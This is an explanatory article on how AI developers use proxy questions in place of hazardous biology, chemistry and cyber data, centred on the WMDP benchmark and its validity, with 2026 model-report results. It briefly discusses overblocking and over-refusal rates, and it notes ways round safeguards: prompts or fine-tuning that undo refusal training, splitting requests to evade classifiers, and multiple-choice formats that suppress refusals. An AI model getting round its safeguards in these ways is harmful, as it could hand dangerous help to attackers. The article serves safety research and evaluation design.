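# Proxy and Adjacent-Knowledge Examples in Place of Hazardous Content in AI Safety Data

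## What is a proxy example, and why use one instead of the real thing?

A proxy example is a question, text or task that stands in for hazardous material and that its makers judge safe enough to write down or share. AI developers use proxy examples to train models not to help with biological, chemical or cyber weapons, and to test whether the training worked. Both training and testing require data about these weapons, and that data can itself be dangerous.

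A safeguard must separate dangerous help from harmless help, and in biology or chemistry the two may share vocabulary and most of their basic knowledge. The direct way to teach the difference would be to pay specialists to write thousands of dangerous questions with correct answers, alongside harmless ones. But anyone who obtained that dataset would have an accurate weapons manual. The dataset would also become more dangerous as it became more useful, because the questions most worth including are those a novice can't answer with a search engine. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan et al., 2024) tests models on substitute questions because, it argues, a dataset of the sensitive information itself would make attackers more capable.

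Files of this kind do get out. *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (The Next Web, April 2026) describes an attack on Mercor, a start-up that supplies data to AI companies. The attackers got in through a poisoned version of a widely used open-source library, and Meta suspended its work with the firm. The reported losses were personal data and possibly the laboratories' training methods, not weapons knowledge, but a supplier that held dangerous answers could lose them the same way.

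The experts and annotators who write the data also bear some of the risk. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) uses the term "knowing-too-much hazard" for cases where having certain knowledge makes a person a target. Someone who grades dangerous answers for a living learns from them and may become worth bribing or threatening.

### Information hazards and dual-use knowledge

Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. He describes several types. Specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen, are a data hazard. A general idea can be an idea hazard, because a capable reader may work out the details alone. Pointing out the most potent of many possibilities is an attention hazard, even if all of them are already in print, because it spares an adversary a long search.

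Attention hazards matter a good deal for safety data. Deleting the answers from a file of dangerous questions removes most of the data hazard, but the remaining questions still show readers what experts worry about most, and therefore where to look. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a guide from an association of AI developers, reflects this concern by recommending that public reports on a benchmark include one example question with hazardous particulars, such as the name of the virus, blacked out. It puts training data and private datasets in its most restricted tier, which generally excludes even trusted outside researchers.

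Biosecurity researchers debated this question before AI developers did. *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (Esvelt, 2018) discusses a team that assembled horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Nobody disputed that the work was physically harmless, and synthetic biologists already knew that such assembly was possible. Esvelt thought the harm came from publishing the methods, followed by news coverage that explained the implications to everyone else. Esvelt also thought that each new citation of a public hazard makes it a little easier to find, and so deliberately left the references out of one paragraph of the article. The article suggests that the team could have advanced some of the same science by assembling a virus of similar size with no especially deadly relative, which would in effect have been a proxy example.

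Choosing a safe substitute would be easy if dangerous knowledge had an edge. It mostly doesn't. Much of biology is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and harmful ends, and Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, argued that no "bright lines" divide the facts worth keeping secret from the rest. An account of how a common drug works helps doctors, and could also help someone who wants a pathogen to resist that drug. What Lewis and colleagues offer in place of a line is a set of rules of thumb, and they carry over well to the question of whether a proxy is safe enough:

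- A fact is highly hazardous only if it adds much to the harm people could already do with what is widely available.
- Where a harmful project needs several pieces of knowledge, any one piece is less hazardous the more of the others remain unknown. The piece that is hardest to discover is the most hazardous, and it may be a practical knack instead of a published result.
- The same fact can be dangerous in the hands of a state and useless to a lone attacker who lacks the money, equipment or skill to act on it.
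- Hazard changes over time, for instance when a technique becomes cheap.
- Doubt about how hazardous something is should usually count towards caution.

Under these rules, a proxy is safe enough only for certain readers at a certain date, so a question that experts cleared two years ago might be worth reviewing again.

Withholding all hazardous material can also hinder research on how to defend against it. Lewis and colleagues describe two 2013 papers that reported a new type of botulinum toxin, which existing antitoxins apparently did not neutralise. The scientists withheld its genetic sequence until somebody had a treatment, which left few groups able to work on one. When other laboratories received the strain, they found that a known antitoxin worked after all. Similarly, one reason Li and colleagues gave for making a public AI benchmark was that private tests of dangerous knowledge keep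 outside researchers from studying how to reduce it. Proxies let more people work on the problem while putting less dangerous material into the world.

Similarly, *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* tells researchers who want to demonstrate a weakness to take the fewest possible steps towards an actual biological hazard.

AI developers cannot rely on matching requests against a secret list of hazards, because a dangerous request in English can be worded in any number of ways. Esvelt proposed roughly this kind of matching for companies that make DNA to order. One-way encryption would scramble both the customer's order and a database of hazardous sequences, and servers would compare short fragments for exact matches. The experts who fill the database would each add entries without seeing anyone else's. The scheme works for DNA because a dangerous sequence cannot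 change much and stay dangerous. A language safeguard has to generalise from examples instead, and somebody has to decide what those examples contain.

### Four uses of safety data

How much they must contain depends on their purpose. Safety data has four main uses, and an item of each looks different.

| Use | What one item contains | How much of the hazard it must hold |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | A request and the refusal the model should give | A recognisably dangerous request, but no dangerous answer |
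| Safety classifier | A request or an answer, with a label | Little for requests; for answers, text that resembles real dangerous help |
| Knowledge removal | A text to forget or filter out | The knowledge itself, or something so close that removing one removes the other |
| Evaluation | A question with its answer key | A correct answer if the test is of knowledge; only the request if the test is of refusals |

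Refusal training means fine-tuning a model on requests paired with the responses it should give, so that it declines the dangerous ones. Developers also include harmless requests with helpful answers, since a model trained only on refusals might learn to avoid the whole subject. The main weakness, listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of Frontier AI-Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), is that the training changes surface behaviour but leaves the underlying knowledge in place, so further fine-tuning can undo it and clever prompts can get round it.

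A safety classifier is a separate model that flags or blocks requests or answers it classifies as dangerous. Developers train it on labeled examples, which they can have a model write from a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, as Anthropic does for its Constitutional Classifiers. A classifier that screens answers must learn to recognize dangerous answers, which is harder than learning to recognize dangerous questions. Attackers may try to evade a classifier by splitting a dangerous request into steps that each look harmless.

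Knowledge removal includes unlearning and pretraining data filtering. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge. It uses a forget set, the texts whose knowledge should go, and a retain set, the texts whose knowledge should stay. Pretraining data filtering removes chosen texts before training, so the model never learns them. An advantage of filtering is that nobody has to write dangerous text, because any dangerous text to be removed is already in the training corpus. Developers only need a way to recognise it, such as keywords or a classifier. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a model may still infer removed knowledge from related facts that it kept.

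Evaluation means measurement, and the Frontier Model Forum distinguishes three kinds: benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks; red-teaming, in which people probe a model as an attacker would; and controlled studies of what human participants achieve with a model's help. The amount of hazardous content an evaluation needs depends more on its purpose than its format. Testing whether a model knows something dangerous requires an answer key that contains the dangerous information, while testing whether it refuses requires only the request and a judgement on the response.

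Substitutes are most useful to teams that want to erase or measure hazardous knowledge, because these teams have to work closer to the dangerous details than teams that build only refusal data.

### Three things called a proxy

Writers on AI safety use "proxy" for at least three things, often without saying which.

A proxy example can be a substitute for hazardous training content. An unlearning team might collect published papers from fields close to the hazard and train the model to forget them, hoping that this also removes the hazardous knowledge. The approach works only if the safeguard generalises to the real material, which was not used to build it.

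A proxy can also be a substitute for test content. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025), an assessment of one of Amazon's models, relied partly on a dataset whose makers had filtered out sensitive information before release so that the test would not itself become a source of harmful information. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) similarly describes a chemistry benchmark as a "proxy measurement" of hazardous knowledge. The score on such a test is informative only if models that do well on the substitute questions also tend to have the dangerous knowledge.

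Some test makers mask the hazardous details in real items instead of writing new items. *BioDisclose* (2026) is a benchmark of how much biomedical detail models reveal under pressure. Its public version keeps the framing of its 24 scenarios but replaces restricted substances and procedural details with abstract placeholders. Outsiders can inspect how the test works but can't rerun it in full from the placeholders alone.

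The remaining meaning of "proxy" is a harmless task that people perform so that researchers can estimate a dangerous ability. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) gave 153 people with little laboratory experience five tasks that together model the process of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus in the production task was a kind that researchers use to carry genes into cells. All participants had the internet, and half also had leading AI models with their safety classifiers switched off. After eight weeks, 4 of the 77 participants with AI had completed the core sequence of tasks, against 5 of the 76 without it. Participants with AI seemed to do a little better on individual steps. For example, 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of those without AI, a difference just short of statistical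 significance. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

That design contains no hazardous questions or answers, but its result is still some evidence about a dangerous ability. The strength of that evidence depends on whether the harmless tasks are as hard as the real ones, and hard at the same points, which the trial could not test. The result also applies only to models from mid-2025.

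Confusing these meanings can do real damage when a developer uses one set of substitutes for both training and testing. If a safeguard is trained on neighbouring knowledge and then tested on more of the same, it may score very well even if it would miss the real hazard entirely, because neither the training nor the test included that hazard.

### Two ways to get it wrong

Substitutes can cause a safeguard to miss the real hazard or to block harmless science. A safeguard trained on substitutes that differ too much from the real hazard may learn to recognise only the substitutes. If the substitutes closely resemble ordinary research, it may learn to treat that research as dangerous. Li and colleagues make the same point about unlearning, where a developer who specifies the wrong body of knowledge will delete too little or too much.

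The usual measure of wrongful blocking is the false-positive rate, the share of harmless items that a safeguard wrongly flags:

false-positive rate = harmless items flagged ÷ all harmless items

Even a low false-positive rate can matter, because harmless requests vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose a classifier reads a million harmless biology questions and a hundred dangerous ones. With a false-positive rate of 1%, it blocks 10,000 harmless questions. If it also catches 95 of the dangerous ones, fewer than one block in a hundred is correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it still blocks 1,000 harmless questions, which make up more than nine in ten of its blocks.

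Over-refusal is the broader term for declining or blocking a request that should have been answered, whether a classifier blocks it or the model itself refuses. To count over-refusals, researchers need a set of requests that everyone agrees deserve an answer, and that agreement can be hard to get near the boundary of a dual-use subject. Counting refusals also misses damage from unlearning, because a model that has lost harmless virology knowledge along with the dangerous part gives worse answers rather than refusing.

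## How does WMDP test hazardous knowledge without containing it?

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, is a set of several thousand multiple-choice questions about biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions cover specialist knowledge closely related to weapon-making, and researchers use a model's score to estimate whether the model also has weapon-making knowledge. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, organised the project with the data company Scale AI. In their announcement, Li and colleagues describe a consortium of more than twenty academic institutions, technical consultants and industry partners. The work cost over $200,000, or about $50 a question.

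Every question has four options, labeled A to D. The tester compares the probabilities the model gives to the four letters and counts the most probable one as its answer, so a model without the relevant knowledge should score about 25%. The model never writes a reply, so it can't refuse to answer, and its score depends less on its tendency to refuse. Models that write out their answers sometimes refuse. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a risk assessment of a coding model, one of the comparison models refused 0.6% of the biology questions and 1.7% of the chemistry questions. A tester who marks refusals as wrong will slightly underestimate such a model's knowledge.

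### Green, yellow and red knowledge

Li and colleagues divide knowledge into three levels of hazard.

| Level | Biology | Computer security | Role in WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | Textbook facts about cells | Basic definitions, such as what ransomware is | Not tested; models should keep it |
| Yellow | Expert virology, such as techniques for rebuilding viruses from genetic material | Groundwork for finding software flaws, such as working out what a program does without its source code | Tested, and a target for removal |
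| Red | Instructions for making a biological weapon | The ability to attack power grids | Left out; the hope is that it goes when the yellow knowledge goes |

WMDP contains only yellow knowledge, which it uses as a proxy for red knowledge. Anyone with the red knowledge would normally have a lot of the yellow, so a model that lacks the yellow probably lacks the red as well.

Li and colleagues think a low score on WMDP means that a model likely lacks the knowledge needed to help an attacker. They don't think a high score shows that a model is dangerous, because it may be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which uses the chemistry questions to assess a newer model, adds that making a model choose among four options does not show whether it would give hazardous help in a conversation.

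Publishing a good yellow question must also add very little to what an attacker could do, yet knowing the answer must be real evidence of far more dangerous knowledge. These requirements are in tension. Li and colleagues defend some of their biology topics on the grounds that a low-skilled person could readily find most of the material online. That is a good reason to think the questions are safe to publish, but it also means that a model's correct answers alone give an attacker little.

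### From threat models to questions

Before writing any questions, the team drew up a threat model for each subject, describing the steps an attacker would take. The writers then asked what an attacker would need to know at each step.

The biology threat model starts with ideation, where someone plans an attack. The attacker then designs the agent by finding its blueprint, builds it, tests its properties and learns from the results, repeating the cycle until release. The ideation questions cover the history of biological weapons, published research on making pathogens more transmissible or more harmful, and viral vectors, which are viruses engineered to carry genes into cells. The building questions cover methods for reconstructing viruses and knowledge that could widen access to pathogens. The testing and learning questions cover laboratory measurements of viruses.

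Most of WMDP's biology material concerns contagious agents that could cause a pandemic. Li and colleagues also included some material on lethal agents that do not spread between people, but they expect most of the new risk to come from advances in synthetic biology that make contagious agents easier to obtain or modify.

The cyber threat model has four stages:

- reconnaissance, or gathering information about the target;
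- weaponisation and vulnerability discovery, or finding a flaw and writing code that exploits it;
- exploitation, or using that code to get in;
- post-exploitation, or keeping control of the machine without anyone noticing.

WMDP concentrates on weaponisation, which is often the hardest part of an attack. The paper suggests that language models might help with it a great deal because they can work through large amounts of messy data.

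In chemistry, an attacker has to obtain materials, synthesise a compound, purify and check it, transport it unnoticed and deploy it. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker would mostly have to do this outside a regulated laboratory, without the big chemical suppliers or good equipment. Several of the chemistry categories therefore cover how someone might work under those constraints, which an ordinary chemistry course has little reason to teach.

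### Precursors, neighbours and components

The writers had three ways of getting from a red topic to a yellow question, and each relies on a different assumption.

A precursor is knowledge that leads to the hazard. Li and colleagues give the example of research on enhancing existing pathogens, which they treat as a precursor to developing new viruses. The assumption is that the hazardous knowledge depends on the precursor, so a model without the precursor would also lack much of the hazardous knowledge.

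A neighbour is knowledge close to the hazard. Within one chemistry topic, such as synthesis, some questions are harmless and others very sensitive, so the writers collected questions near the boundary between them. They assumed that a model's knowledge just on the harmless side is similar to its knowledge just on the sensitive side. This is plausible if models learn both from similar text, but the chemistry doesn't guarantee it.

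A component is knowledge that forms part of the hazard. A cyberweapon works only if it has a payload that does the damage, a mechanism that triggers it and a way of infecting machines. Some components are also useful to ordinary programmers, so the writers chose ones that are mainly offensive.

Suppose a museum wants to find out which of several locksmiths could open its old safe, but doesn't want the opening procedure written down where a burglar might read it. The museum could ask them about related knowledge instead.

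| Kind of proxy | What the museum asks | Why the answer is informative | Where the inference could break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor | How does a combination lock work inside? | A locksmith needs this to work out an unknown combination | Someone who found the combination in an old letter needs no theory |
| Neighbour | How would you open the model that the same maker sold a year later? | Locksmiths who have studied one model have usually studied the other | The maker may have changed the lock in between |
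| Component | Where is the steel in this safe's door thickest? | Anyone who drills the door has to know where not to drill | A locksmith may know this and still be unable to open the safe, or may open it without drilling |

A locksmith who knows about the steel but can't open the safe gives the museum a false alarm. The person with the letter is more worrying, because they would fail the precursor question and still open the safe. Similarly, if a language model had memorised a dangerous procedure without learning the science behind it, its WMDP score would be falsely reassuring.

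Component questions can also give false reassurance when there is more than one route to the target, because a model that lacks the knowledge for one route may still know another. Even if every route requires the same piece of knowledge, an attacker may be able to find it elsewhere, and then the model's ignorance of it offers little protection.

A model can answer a neighbour question correctly without having the hazardous knowledge, or have the hazardous knowledge and answer wrongly, since neither piece of knowledge depends on the other. Neighbour questions work as a proxy only if the two are correlated, so researchers have to measure that correlation. Li and colleagues did one such check in biology, using 122 sensitive questions they had kept out of the public set.

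### How reviewers screened the questions

Choosing yellow topics does not guarantee that every question stays yellow, so the team also screened the questions themselves:

1. At least two experts from different organisations checked each question for quality.
2. Specialists in each subject flagged questions that they considered sensitive, and the team immediately dropped every flagged question.
3. Most of the concerns were about biology and chemistry. In those subjects, two additional specialists judged whether each question was sensitive.
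4. With help from outside lawyers, the team assessed the benchmark against two sets of US export rules, one for arms and one that includes dual-use goods. Both sets of rules cover technical information as well as physical objects.

The specialists who flagged questions used their own ideas of what was risky. This probably caught hazards that a single written standard would have missed, but it also made the line between yellow and red depend partly on the reviewer. Dropping every flagged question errs towards caution, as Lewis and colleagues recommend. The cyber questions, the largest group, did not get the additional cross-check.

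Reviewing questions one at a time also can't rule out an attention hazard from the collection as a whole. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark "may inadvertently serve as a roadmap for malicious use", and they offer the screening as their main protection. They also consulted outside biosecurity experts about which areas of biology to cover. That seems the more relevant safeguard here, because the collection would serve as a roadmap through its list of topics.

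### What the benchmark contains

WMDP exists in two sizes, and papers cite both.

| Subject | First release | Revised set |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 1,520 | 1,273 |
| Cyber | 2,225 | 1,987 |
| Chemistry | 412 | 408 |
| Total | 4,157 | 3,668 |

The announcement gives a total of 4,157 questions, and the conference version that Li and colleagues published in July 2024 gives 3,668. One version of the paper has both totals, with 4,157 in the abstract and a breakdown in the appendix that adds up to 3,668. The revision removed 247 biology, 238 cyber and 4 chemistry questions. The published abstract gives no reason for the change.

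Later work mostly uses the revised set. Inspect Evals' *WMDP*, a ready-to-run copy in a public library of AI tests, has 3,668 questions. The two model reports from 2026 also use the revised counts for the subjects they test. This means scores from the first release are not strictly comparable with recent ones, especially in biology, where about one question in six was removed.

More than half of the revised set is about computer security, so an average over all the questions would mostly measure cyber knowledge. The *Beam Model Technical Report* avoids this by reporting chemistry separately.

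The questions are also spread unevenly within each subject. Four of the six biology categories are:

- enhanced pathogens, with 233 questions;
- dual-use virology, with 228;
- viral vectors, with 228;
- expanding access to pathogens, with 135.

The other two, on the history of biological weapons and on reconstructing and editing viruses, account for the remaining 449. In the cyber set, weaponisation and vulnerability discovery cover 1,242 of the 1,987 questions, while reconnaissance has 20. Chemistry has 127 questions on general knowledge of the target materials, 78 on synthesis, 65 on deployment, 19 on purification and 15 on avoiding detection.

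These counts limit how much anyone can learn from a score. If a model gets a share *p* of *n* questions right, the usual 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* lists WMDP scores for Llama 4 Maverick, an openly available model, of 86.4% in biology, give or take 1.8 percentage points, and 76.5% in chemistry, give or take 4.2. A model that answered half of the 15 questions about avoiding detection correctly would have a margin of roughly 25 points. So although the threat models follow an attack step by step, the benchmark often can't show which step a model knows least about.

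### What the writers left out

Some of WMDP's gaps are deliberate, most clearly the one on releasing pathogens. The benchmark covers release mainly through questions about historical attacks. Li and colleagues added nothing further about releasing agents that could cause a pandemic because they judged the information too sensitive. They also say that some areas of dual-use biology cannot appear in a public benchmark even as a list of topics. They describe no group of questions written specifically for the design step, where an attacker would look for an agent's genetic blueprint.

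WMDP mostly leaves out defensive knowledge, such as laboratory safety procedures, for a different reason. Other researchers were going to use WMDP as a target for removing knowledge from models, so models might lose any knowledge it covered.

The benchmark's name is also broader than its contents. WMDP has no radiological or nuclear section, although Li and colleagues open by citing a 2023 US executive order that asked for work on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks.

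The gap on release matters even if a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, because an attacker might get one some other way and need help only with releasing it. A low WMDP score would be almost no evidence of whether the model could give that help. Reviewers also removed whatever worried them most, so the remaining questions are tilted towards the less dangerous parts of each subject, and the benchmark has to rely most heavily on inference for the most dangerous parts.

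A more basic objection is that knowledge isn't what stops people from making biological weapons. Perhaps the real obstacle is getting materials and equipment, in which case a test of knowledge measures the wrong thing. Li and colleagues give three replies:

- Materials and equipment may become easier to get, as laboratories automate, outside firms take on more of the work and amateur laboratories spread.
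- Some knowledge helps people get round the material obstacles, for example by showing them where the controls on made-to-order DNA are weak.
- Knowing about more dangerous agents raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles stay in place.

The second reply looks strongest because it doesn't depend on a forecast and WMDP does include questions of that kind. None of the replies establishes how much of the difficulty is practical skill. The biology questions test some practical skill, such as knowing how to troubleshoot an experiment, but a multiple-choice test can cover only what someone can put into words. The skill that can't be put into words may well matter, since few of the novices in Hong and colleagues' trial finished the core tasks even with AI.

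## Do proxy questions measure the hazardous knowledge?

Li and colleagues, who built WMDP, tested this directly once, in biology. Specialists reviewing the questions had flagged 122 as too sensitive to publish, and the team kept these secret as a hold-out set, used only to check a benchmark or safeguard. If the public questions are a good proxy, a model should do about as well on the private ones, and a model that loses the knowledge tested by the public questions should also lose what the private ones test.

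### The 122 withheld questions

Li and colleagues tested two openly available models, Zephyr-7B and Yi-34B, on both sets. They then applied CUT, an unlearning method they had developed, and repeated the tests. On the public biology questions, Zephyr's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and Yi's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Random guessing would give about 25%. Each model's accuracy on the private questions was similar to its accuracy on the public ones, before and after unlearning.

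The WMDP paper concluded that its benchmark is a reasonable proxy for especially hazardous biology knowledge. The result does rule out the possibility that CUT removed only what the public questions cover. If it had, the models would have kept scoring around 65% and 75% on the private set, and a gap of 35 points or more would have been obvious.

A smaller gap could easily have gone unnoticed. For Zephyr's original score, the usual margin of error on 122 questions is

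1.96 × √(0.655 × 0.345 ÷ 122) ≈ 0.084

or about 8 percentage points either way, and the margins for the other scores are similar. So if a model got 30% of the private questions right, its accuracy on a much larger set of such questions could be anywhere from about 22% to 38%.

Two models are also a small sample. The check produced four pairs of scores, two high and two low, which agree mostly because unlearning lowered the public and private scores together. CUT is fairly imprecise, and it also greatly reduced Zephyr's score on the virology questions in MMLU, a general exam for language models. A method that damages that much virology knowledge would probably lower scores on almost any virology questions, including ones with little connection to WMDP. A better test would check whether, across many models with different training, those with higher public scores also have higher private scores.

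The bigger problem is that the private questions probably weren't very different from the public ones. Both came from the same writing process, with the same threat models and multiple-choice format, and the writers were aiming for yellow knowledge throughout. A question was made private because a reviewer thought it was too sensitive to release. The private set may therefore be slightly more sensitive yellow knowledge, still far from instructions for making a weapon. Li and colleagues compared answers to some related questions with answers to some slightly more revealing ones, but didn't test the hazardous knowledge itself.

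Outsiders can't repeat the check because the questions are secret. Li and colleagues also report no equivalent check for chemistry or computer security, which together make up about two thirds of the revised benchmark.

Even if public and private scores matched perfectly, WMDP could help ease concern about a model only if the model scored low. Li and colleagues treat a low score as a sign that a model lacks the knowledge, but they don't treat a high score as a sign that it is dangerous.

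### Right answers without the biology

Some of the questions are easy to guess. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study of filtering hazardous biology out of training data, found that always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of WMDP's biology questions right. A model with no relevant knowledge could score well above the 25% expected from random guessing.

They made two harder subsets in response. For the first, they showed three other language models only the answer options and dropped the questions where the models still found the correct answer. This removed nearly a third of the revised set, leaving 868 of 1,273 questions. Luck can't explain much of this, because three models guessing independently would all be right on only about one question in 64, or roughly 20 in total. Some of the dropped questions may have been good, though. If three of the options are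 false statements about biology, a model can find the true one by knowing biology.

The other subset has 1,076 questions, and the model never sees the options side by side. The tester instead calculates how probable the model finds each answer as a continuation of the question, corrected for length. One way to write this is

score of an answer = (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ) ÷ *n*

where *n* is the number of tokens (the words or word fragments that the model processes) and each *p* is the probability the model gives to a token after reading everything before it. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. Without the division by *n*, short answers would tend to win just by having fewer tokens. O'Brien and colleagues left out questions that only make sense with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above" as an answer.

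Patterns in test questions that let a model guess the answers can mislead researchers who are trying to remove knowledge as well as those trying to measure it. O'Brien and colleagues trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting their scores to fall. The scores often rose for models that had never learned the filtered material. False documents shouldn't teach correct answers, so the team suspects that the text made the models more attuned to biology in general, and so better at exploiting those patterns.

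The 46% figure also makes the unlearning results harder to interpret. Zephyr and Yi both ended up at about 30%, well below what they could have got by picking the longest answer. If they had been using patterns like this before unlearning, some of the fall in their scores came from losing test-taking ability rather than knowledge of biology. The private questions probably had similar patterns, in which case the same loss would have lowered both scores and made the two sets of questions look more closely related than they are.

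### A knowledge score is not a refusal score

Multiple choice creates a different problem for anyone who reads a WMDP score as a measure of how safely a model behaves. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave two small, openly available models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, the WMDP questions both in the usual multiple-choice format and as open questions without the options, slightly reworded where necessary. They asked each open question ten times with Llama and eight times with Qwen, and counted replies containing phrases such as "I cannot" as refusals.

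The models refused a substantial share of the questions in open-ended form, Llama much more often than Qwen. They almost never refused in multiple-choice form, even on questions that Llama had declined at least six times out of ten. The models answered these often-refused questions correctly about as often as the ones they never refused, so they had knowledge they would decline to give in a normal conversation.

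The team then looked inside the models to see why. When Llama was given an open question that it tended to refuse, the probability of the first word of a refusal rose gradually from about layer 11. With multiple choice, the probability of the correct letter jumped between layers 15 and 18, and the refusal never built up. Epifantsev and colleagues then switched off the ten attention heads (components that move information between words) that contributed most to choosing a letter. On questions that Llama mostly refused when asked openly, the probability of the correct letter fell from about 0.77 to 0.65, and the probability of a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05. Switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. This is decent evidence that picking a letter competes with refusing, at least in Llama, but a refusal probability of 0.05 is very low. The effect was weaker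 in Qwen.

The lack of refusals helps when measuring knowledge, but it means a developer can't use WMDP to find out whether refusal training worked. A model that refuses every dangerous request and a model that refuses none could get the same score. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a test of refusals in biology, treats knowledge tests and refusal tests as different categories of evaluation.

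### Do high scores still distinguish models?

Developers still report WMDP scores in 2026, usually alongside harder tests. One of these is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, developed with the Center for AI Safety. Its questions are about fixing virology experiments that have gone wrong, which is closer than factual recall to the help an inexperienced attacker would need. VCT is also a proxy, since it leaves out explicitly hazardous material. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, 172 of its 279 questions require images, so developers who test only text use a smaller part of it.

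*Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026) used both tests before concluding that the model was safe to release. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* used both to compare its coding model, CWM, with three models already openly available.

| Model | Who tested it | WMDP biology | VCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova 1.0 Pro | Amazon | 82% | 15% |
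| Nova 2.0 Lite | Amazon | 82% | 29% |
| Nova Premier | Amazon | 84% | 30% |
| CWM | Meta | 78.1% | 23.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder | Meta | 83.2% | 25.7% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | Meta | 86.4% | 27.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Meta | 86.3% | 40.7% |

Meta used only 101 text questions from VCT, so VCT scores from the two companies aren't strictly comparable. But within each company's results, models with nearly the same WMDP score can have very different VCT scores. Nova 2.0 Lite matches Nova 1.0 Pro on WMDP and scores nearly twice as high on VCT. Llama 4 Maverick and gpt-oss-120b differ by 0.1 points on WMDP and by 13.4 on VCT, somewhat more than the combined margin of error of about 11 points.

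WMDP's biology questions can still identify a weaker model, as they do with CWM, but they no longer separate the stronger ones well. The table includes none of the best models of late 2026, whose scores would probably be even closer together. The questions have also been public since 2024, so newer models' training data may include them.

Chemistry scores have slightly more room to rise. They ranged from 64.6% to 76.5% in Meta's comparison and from 63% to 71% in Amazon's, but with only 408 questions, each score has a margin of error of more than 4 points.

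In computer security, WMDP scores matched practical ability poorly. Of the four models Meta tested, Llama 4 Maverick had the highest score, at 70.5%, and gpt-oss-120b the lowest, at 61.4%. Meta also gave the models 40 hacking challenges from past competitions, with ten attempts at each. gpt-oss-120b solved the most, 11, and Llama 4 Maverick the fewest, 7. The difference of four challenges could be chance, but if the multiple-choice score were a good guide to practical ability, Llama 4 Maverick would probably have solved more than gpt-oss-120b.

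### What developers conclude from the scores

Li and colleagues' original argument doesn't quite cover how the two companies use WMDP. Neither model scores low enough to suggest missing knowledge. Meta argues that releasing CWM is unlikely to add much risk because it did no better than models anyone can already download. This seems reasonable, but it depends on the tests tracking the dangerous ability, and on the comparison models not being dangerous in a way that another similar model would make worse.

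Meta also commissioned private tests that come closer to the hazardous knowledge. For one, outside experts chose 15 low-risk organisms with properties similar to those of high-risk agents and wrote 60 protocols for obtaining and growing them. They turned these into 400 multiple-choice questions about missing steps and errors. Scores ranged from 43.6% for CWM to 51.0% for Qwen3-Coder, well below the maximum. As with WMDP, the scores indicate knowledge of the high-risk agents only if the substitutes are similar enough to them, which Meta's report doesn't test.

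Krishna and colleagues describe Nova 2.0 Lite's WMDP scores as typical of leading models, but they also rely on other evidence, including a study by an outside firm, Nemesys Insights. The study had nearly 800 participants and measured uplift, meaning how much a model improves what people can do. The firm judged the model to be below Amazon's overall danger threshold but found a meaningful uplift in planning radiological attacks, so Amazon added safeguards. WMDP has no radiological questions, so no WMDP score could have revealed the one problem the study found.

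VCT also has limits as a way of clearing models. Krishna and colleagues report that expert virologists average 22.1%, even with internet access. Every model in Meta's comparison scored above Meta's similar figure for experts, although CWM was only barely ahead. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, notes that by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 had already outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. OpenAI reports a similar result in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), where every model tested beat the human average of 40% on 350 unpublished virology questions from SecureBio. Keeping the questions unpublished at least makes it unlikely that the models had seen the answers.

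Developers could once cite below-expert scores as a reason not to worry. METR argues that this no longer works for most biology benchmarks, and that benchmarks alone are no longer enough to assess risk. Some developers have responded by treating their models as potentially dangerous. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and that OpenAI kept its "High" biological and chemical risk classification for GPT-5.5.

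### Novices in a real laboratory

Beating experts on a test doesn't show that a model can turn a beginner into a competent experimenter. Hong and colleagues designed a trial to test whether it can, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. They chose the AI models partly for their high VCT scores, so the trial also tests whether those scores translate into practical help.

Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions in a stocked laboratory. They received safety training and a list of goals, but no protocols, and had to work out which supplies they needed from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome in advance, randomly assigned participants to have AI or the internet alone, and kept the assessors from knowing who had AI. Only nine people completed the core sequence, and the AI group did no better than the internet-only group.

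That result isn't evidence of a large benefit, but it isn't strong evidence against one, because so few people finished. The designers expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. With completion rates as low as those observed, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

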